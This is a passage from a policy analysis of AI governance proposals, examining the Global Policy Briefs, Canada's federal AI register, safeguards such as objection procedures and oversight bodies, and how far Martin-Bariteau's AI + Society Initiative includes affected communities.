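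The conflict resolution layer lets people challenge a decision. They could complain to an AI ombudsperson or a help desk. The brief also cites an "AI objection" from the German state of Schleswig-Holstein. The objection cancels an automated decision and sends the case to a human, without disadvantaging the person who objected. The brief relies on the state's 2021 AI strategy and does not report how often people have used the procedure or how their cases turned out. Agencies would also have to accept legal responsibility for decisions made with AI.

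Two figures support this layer. For the first, Régis and colleagues cite a 2024 New York Times investigation, which found that Spanish police followed the risk score from a system for combating gender-based violence in 95% of cases. They read this as a sign that officers defer to the machine. Officers may be deferring, but they would also agree with a good score most of the time. A better test would be how often they overrode the score when other evidence contradicted it. The figure does show that human involvement changed few outcomes, so an objection procedure needs a reviewer who looks at the case afresh.

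The second figure, from the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI, is that only 35 countries have frameworks for redress when a government AI system harms someone. The brief doesn't say how many countries the index assessed, so readers can't calculate what share of them that is. The figure could also overstate how many countries offer a working remedy, since a framework may do little in practice for the person harmed.

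In the oversight layer, bodies with members from civil society, universities, industry and unions would monitor systems continuously. Governments would also protect whistleblowers and security researchers who reveal failures in the public interest. Protecting these people is the part of the brief closest to Martin-Bariteau's earlier work, since it was the subject of their Harvard fellowship and one of the points from the 2024 roundtable. The brief recommends "strong protections" but doesn't specify, for instance, whether an employee could go straight to the press, or whether a researcher who tests a government system without permission would be safe from prosecution. Canada already has a disclosure law for public servants, and MPs were studying a bill to amend it a year before the roundtable (House of Commons Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates, *Evidence*, 2023).

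Régis and colleagues also argue that governments should plan for failure. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals and emergency services. In 2025 a fire at a South Korean data centre disabled 647 government systems. Neither was an AI failure, but AI depends on the same computers and on a similarly small number of suppliers. They recommend fallback procedures and stress tests, so that an office can keep paying benefits when its software is down. These measures work best against obvious failures. A system that keeps running but gives wrong answers would not trigger the fallback, so the other safeguards still matter.

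### Did Canada make AI registers mandatory?

Régis and colleagues present Canada as a model for "making the creation of AI registers mandatory", but their source does not support this. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announces a single register of more than 400 systems from 42 institutions and does not call it mandatory. The government had promised the register in the federal AI strategy and in an open-government plan, but those promises did not create a legal duty. At least one department, Employment and Social Development Canada, does require its own teams to register AI projects.

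Das and colleagues note that since 2019 a Treasury Board directive has required federal agencies to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment when they deploy an automated decision system. The brief proposes extending this requirement to every AI tool. Das and colleagues found that 86% of the registered systems are for internal use, so the extension would cover many low-stakes tools as well as some that influence decisions unnoticed. The government has found that mandatory reviews improve oversight but add work for project teams. A short form for low-risk tools would limit the extra work.

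The register is a rough first version. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Scassa calls it a "conversation starter" but still considers the commitment important. She suggests adding details of human oversight, evidence of performance and links to each system's impact assessment. She also points out that internal uses of generative AI can affect the public, for example when officials use it to summarise material that shapes policy. Ottawa did something similar when it used AI to translate and summarise the public's submissions on AI for All.

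Das and colleagues are more critical. They found only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations in the register, and 24.4% of entries did not specify what data the system used. Many entries did not mention any risk of error, even for tasks such as classification where some errors are inevitable. They conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability", meaning that people can see that a system exists but learn little that would help them dispute its results. They studied only the register's text, so an entry that omits staff training does not prove that staff had none. The omission still matters because outsiders have only the text to rely on.

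The government consulted the public on improvements from January to March 2026. As of June, it planned to report the results in the autumn and was still working on the next version, according to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*.

### An illustration: Michigan's false fraud accusations

Régis and colleagues write that the use of AI in Michigan led to nearly 40,000 people being falsely accused of unemployment benefit fraud, citing a 2024 article in Tech Policy Press for the figure. They do not apply their own safeguards to the case, so the following illustration does, with invented numbers.

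An impact assessment before launch would have made the agency consider what happens to a claimant if the system is wrong. Because a mistake means a false accusation of fraud, the agency should have tested the system on old cases that investigators had already settled. A high error rate would have shown up before anyone received a letter. The fault is easiest to catch at this stage, but only if the agency tests honestly and publishes the result. With a label on the letter, claimants would have known that software had flagged them.

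Suppose the agency launched anyway and accused 1,000 people in the first month. With an AI objection procedure, 100 of them object, and human reviewers clear 80. Those 80 escape a penalty, provided the agency waits for the review before collecting money. The 900 who didn't object still face one. Some may be guilty, and others may not have understood the letter or known they could object.

An oversight body could estimate how many of the silent 900 were innocent by investigating a random sample of 100. If 70 turned out to be innocent, it would estimate that about 630 of the 900 were, and would have good reason to demand that the agency stop. A caseworker with legal protection might have reported the problem even earlier. But while the brief's oversight bodies would monitor, evaluate and improve systems, the brief does not clearly give them the power to suspend one, so the harm could continue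 even after they had documented it.

Employment and Social Development Canada also uses AI in this area, to identify possible misuse of Old Age Security, the public pension, and to deal with backlogs in recalculating Employment Insurance claims, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026). The note does not suggest that software makes the final decision in these cases. The Spanish figure is a reason to check how often Canadian officials disagree with the software.

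### How slow is too slow?

The delay caused by all this preparation can also harm people. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* lists missed improvements in services as a risk of not using AI. Canada's immigration department has used AI models to speed up more than 7 million routine cases, according to the Government of Canada. Transport Canada's screening of inbound air cargo for explosives went from covering 6% of flights to all of them. The government picked these examples to promote its strategy and gives no error rates for them, but the benefits are plausible. If the immigration department had needed to redesign its whole application process first, many applicants would have waited longer.

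Régis and colleagues agree that waiting for every risk to disappear "would be a mistake". They argue that public services would fall further behind private ones, and that people would lose more confidence in government. But few people think governments should wait that long. The brief gives no rule for the harder question of how much redesign, training and assessment a department must finish before it starts using AI. The stakes of the decision would be a sensible guide. A department could start using a translation tool after a short review, but it should go through the full sequence before using a system that can cut off someone's income.

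At the brief's launch, IVADO credited Régis with the advice that governments should go "slow and steady, while being ambitious from the start". Martin-Bariteau also endorsed this advice as one of the brief's eight authors, since the brief ends with nearly the same words. One federal project suggests that this approach need not be very slow. GCtranslate, a translation tool for public servants, launched in one department in June 2025, expanded to seven institutions that September, and began rolling out to 43 institutions with about 270,000 users in April 2026. A system for detecting benefits fraud would need a longer trial, because a false accusation can take months to overturn, while a bad translation is usually obvious the same day.

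## Whom do they want AI governance to include and protect?

Martin-Bariteau wants AI governance to protect people whom technology already tends to serve badly. The AI + Society Initiative, which they direct, names women, youth, seniors, Indigenous people, LGBTQ people, racialized communities, people with disabilities and linguistic minorities. The initiative has done more to bring scholars together than to give these groups a say, although it helped pay for a useful project with a First Nations organisation in Quebec.

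### Many disciplines and many voices

Suppose a hospital buys software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. A doctor can judge the medical logic, an engineer can measure the error rate, and a lawyer can work out who is liable for a mistake. Combining their knowledge is interdisciplinary work. Participation means giving influence to the people the software affects, such as patients and nurses. A deaf patient may know nothing about machine learning but will notice that the intake system depends on a phone call. A project can do one without the other. Ten professors from ten departments may never have waited in that emergency room, and a public meeting could approve software with a flaw that only a statistician would catch.

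Martin-Bariteau argued for mixing disciplines when the Initiative began in 2020. They told 3BL Media about an automatic soap dispenser that worked for a light-skinned hand but not a dark-skinned one, and about Google Photos, which had labelled pictures of a man and his friends "Gorillas". They said developers have to teach algorithms to recognise differences in skin colour and language, or the software will reproduce bias. Their team would therefore draw on medicine, law, engineering, the arts and social sciences.

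Better testing could have caught both faults without any public involvement. But Martin-Bariteau also asked whether society can accept a fully automated vehicle, and answered, "We don't know." That question is a good reason to involve the public, because engineers can estimate how many people such cars would kill but have no special authority to decide how many deaths are acceptable, or whether pedestrians should bear the risk so that passengers can travel more easily.

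The Initiative's inclusion programme aims to develop "participatory" methods for designing AI, and the University of Ottawa says that the Initiative will develop part of its outreach, including tools and white papers, "in collaboration with the general public". In a 2023 call for conference posters, however, the university wrote that most outreach would be developed "with the general public in mind", which does not require consulting the public.

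### What the Initiative has produced

According to the University of Ottawa, the Initiative focuses on "avoiding the amplification of global digital injustices through AI for affected communities". Moving government services to a chatbot that worked well in English but badly in Inuktitut, for example, would deepen existing inequalities. The inclusion programme also covers northern and remote communities and developing countries.

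The Initiative has supported postdoctoral fellows in AI and inclusion, surveillance and environmental justice, along with dozens of students, according to the University of Ottawa's list of members and alumni. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers in the inclusion programme began a database on contact-tracing apps and designed impact assessments for them. They also planned videos and lesson plans to teach young Canadians about AI, with printed copies for communities that needed them, according to the University of Ottawa. The plan gives young people no say in how AI is designed or used.

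For the First Nations project, Karine Gentelet, a sociologist at the Université du Québec en Outaouais, and law students from Ottawa compiled *Digital and Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2024), a directory of guidelines and protocols. The First Nations of Quebec and Labrador Health and Social Services Commission published it in its toolbox for research with Indigenous communities. The toolbox is for First Nations decision-makers as well as researchers, according to the University of Ottawa, and the Initiative's Scotiabank fund supported the work. In the directory, the Commission describes it as part of an effort to write AI ethics guidelines for First Nations in Quebec. Gentelet also belonged to the working group behind a set of such guidelines, according to *The Digital Territory of First Nations Quebec-Labrador*, a notice from Obvia, a Quebec research observatory on AI.

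In this case a First Nations body controls the publication and can use it to set its own rules. That gives it more influence than most consultations offer. Gentelet, the students and the Commission deserve most of the credit. Martin-Bariteau directed the programme that helped fund them.

The Initiative also publishes *Global Emerging Voices in AI and Society*, a University of Ottawa blog by junior scholars, with posts on automated housing tools, deepfake pornography and Quebec's social benefits. Faculty members do not supervise the posts, and the opinions are the writers' own. In *Addressing gender bias in AI*, a post directly relevant to Martin-Bariteau's proposals, Seval and Gadoni Canaan examine Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessments and argue that a static assessment cannot fully protect people against gender bias. This is a fair concern about relying on a review before launch, since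 a system's users and the data it receives can change afterwards.

### Shaping AI for Just Futures

The Initiative held its largest public discussion of these subjects in Ottawa from 18 to 20 October 2023. The conference aimed to amplify the voices of the groups in the Initiative's mission, according to the University of Ottawa's *Shaping AI for Just Futures* (2023). Panel topics included equality, migration, technology-facilitated abuse and the justice system.

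Martin-Bariteau chaired the opening panel, on regulation around the world. The University of Ottawa's account of the discussion, *Shaping AI for just futures*, reports the speakers' views but none from Martin-Bariteau. Caroline Ncube, of the University of Cape Town, said that many African states have adopted AI as users, and called for regulation that protects human rights, especially those of vulnerable people. She also wanted open governance, so that industry could not capture the regulators. Nagla Rizk, an economist at the American University in Cairo, wanted AI regulation to grow out of a fairer innovation strategy covering gig work, skills and privacy. She worried that large companies' control of data kept small firms out of the market.

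Sergio Branco, from the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, argued that AI changes so fast that overly specific laws soon become obsolete. His preference for broad principles is in tension with Lévesque and Martin-Bariteau's complaint, six months earlier, that AIDA left too much for the government to fill in. Marcelo Thompson, of the University of Hong Kong, doubted that anyone could regulate technology without imposing political values. If he is right, it matters a great deal who takes part when governments write the rules.

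The organisers took steps to widen attendance. Canada's International Development Research Centre paid for travel, accommodation and registration for some Majority World researchers, and the opening lecture was free. Civil society groups otherwise paid $75 for a regular ticket. Although the conference was meant to amplify linguistic minorities, the talks were in English only; the poster session was in English and French. The University of Ottawa's full programme, *Shaping AI for Just Futures*, lists panels made up largely of scholars. Some speakers may well have belonged to the groups they discussed, but the programme has no session dedicated to community organisations.

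### Unequal harm in the two briefs

Régis, Effoduh and Célia Zolynski, a law professor in Paris, also spoke at the conference and later worked on the Global Policy Briefs. In *AI in the Ballot Box*, Régis and colleagues cite a Digital Forensic Research Lab study of Brazil's October 2024 local elections. It found at least 75 cases in which politicians or their supporters had used AI to make campaign images, audio or video. Five women candidates were victims of deepfake pornography.

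Five known cases are too few to show how common the practice was, but the harm extends beyond them. As the brief points out, such attacks often discourage women from taking public roles, so voters may lose potential candidates. That effect would have fallen outside AIDA's definition of harm, which covered only losses to individuals. The brief's labelling rule would not help much either, because a pornographic fake still humiliates its target when viewers know it is fake. Its proposal to make platforms remove harmful AI-generated content would help more, provided they act within hours.

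The election brief also reports that, during the 2024 US presidential campaign, testers found that AI models gave inconsistent election information across languages. Its proposed rules for chatbots would not require companies to test their models in every language a country's voters use. Such a requirement would matter in Canada, where Martin-Bariteau's Initiative lists French and Indigenous languages among its concerns.

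*Governing with AI* considers people who may not know that a machine has influenced a decision about them. Régis and colleagues cite a survey finding that two-thirds of South Africans have never heard of AI or have little or no understanding of it, and conclude that people there are unlikely to challenge AI-assisted decisions meaningfully. That limits how much the brief's labels and right to object can help them. Rachel Adams co-wrote both the brief and the article it cites for the survey finding.

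The same brief criticises governments for leaving affected communities out of the design of AI systems. It proposes working closely with "end users" and making public servants "co-designers", involved from defining the problem to testing early versions, but it leaves the public's role vague. Front-line staff deserve to be co-designers, but they cannot stand in for claimants. A caseworker may want software that shortens the queue, while a claimant may want more time to explain an unusual situation.

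Elsewhere, the brief proposes a support team to give departments expertise and separate oversight bodies to represent outside interests. A disability organisation could sit on one of these bodies as part of civil society, but the brief does not reserve seats for the people a particular system affects.

Some of the inequality the brief describes is between countries. Smaller states have little regulatory capacity and barely take part in setting international standards, so large AI companies can more easily dictate terms to them. Besides joint purchasing of AI, the brief recommends partnerships among Majority World governments, which could share tools and expertise and set up regional support teams. Its example of shared technology is X-Road, an Estonian-led system for exchanging data between public institutions, now used in 20 countries. The three users it names are Finland, Ukraine and Japan,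 so the example is little evidence of how partnerships among poorer states would work. A government with more bargaining power could still exclude its own minorities.

### Who wrote the briefs?

In a December 2024 interview with Vatican News, Martin-Bariteau said that technology "isn't neutral" because people decide how to design it. Policy advice similarly depends on who writes it. In *AI and democracy*, Leszczynski and Bordoni (2024) report their view that the response must involve governments, civil society and the private sector.

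Both author groups were international. Régis and colleagues describe the second as representing North and South America, Africa, Europe and Asia. The two authors with the clearest links to Africa, Effoduh and Adams, held university posts in Toronto and Cambridge. The groups were less varied by discipline, and their range was narrow for a programme built on interdisciplinary work. Five of the election brief's seven authors were law professors, as were six of the eight people who wrote *Governing with AI*. The others worked on public policy, e-government and the social effects of AI.

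Neither brief describes hearings or interviews with affected communities. It would be impossible to consult every group that a seven-page brief for governments worldwide might affect, and experts can pass on what they have learned from communities they work with. But IVADO (2026), in its plan for equity, diversity and inclusion, calls "collaborating with the communities involved" an essential requirement for its main research programme. Both retreats took place before the plan came out, so the requirement did not apply to them, though they would not have met it.

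The translations are a real effort to reach readers whom policy research usually ignores. *Governing with AI* is available in Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Pidgin as well as English, French, German and Italian, though the 2026 list includes no Indigenous language spoken in Canada. *AI for Inside Ballot Box* (Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues, 2025), the Pidgin version of the election brief, appeared in the University of Ottawa's repository five months after the original's release. Translation lets more people read and criticise the recommendations, but only after the authors have settled them.

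Neither brief discusses Indigenous peoples, disability or race in Canada. Martin-Bariteau talked about racial bias in technology in 2020, and the Initiative names all these groups in its mission, but neither appears to have published a specific policy proposal for any of them. But in October 2025, colleagues Kelly Bronson and Anne Pasek led a white paper on a Canadian approach to AI that made reconciliation with Indigenous peoples one of its central aims, according to the University of Ottawa.

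### What AIDA's critics asked for

Other critics of AIDA were much more specific about whom the government should consult and what it should forbid. In *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights*, Tessono, Stevens and colleagues asked the industry department to formally consult groups representing Indigenous, Black and other racialized people, LGBTQ people, disabled people and people on low incomes. They wanted a right to appeal algorithmic decisions and strong default protections for children. They also wanted to ban systems that exploit people's age or disability, and to allow automated identification by face or other biometric data only in very limited cases.

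Bans like these can protect a group without requiring each member to prove personal loss. Martin-Bariteau has endorsed the same approach for elections in the 2025 brief, which proposes prohibiting misleading AI content to protect all voters. They have not proposed comparable bans for hiring or policing, where the groups in the Initiative's mission may face more frequent harm.

Brandusescu and Sieber want public participation at every stage of legislation. They also want rights for the workers behind AI, including content moderators in poorer countries traumatised by the work. Neither brief mentions these workers. Their history of federal policy also shows how consultation can limit debate. In 2018 the industry department held 30 roundtables on its digital strategy, with 580 participants. Invitees included women, youth and Indigenous peoples. The department organised the discussions around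 making Canada "a nation of innovators", so participants could suggest how to reach that goal but had little room to question it.

Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University, said in March 2026 that Canada still had "too little meaningful public consultation" about how to use AI, and too little action on the protections people say they want (Western News, *Joanna Redden awarded Dorothy Killam Fellowship for AI research*, 2026). Consultation takes time, and small community groups often have few staff to spare for it. The Global Policy Briefs could make a modest start by paying a few of these groups to comment on each draft before the authors leave Rome, and by publishing what the authors changed in response.
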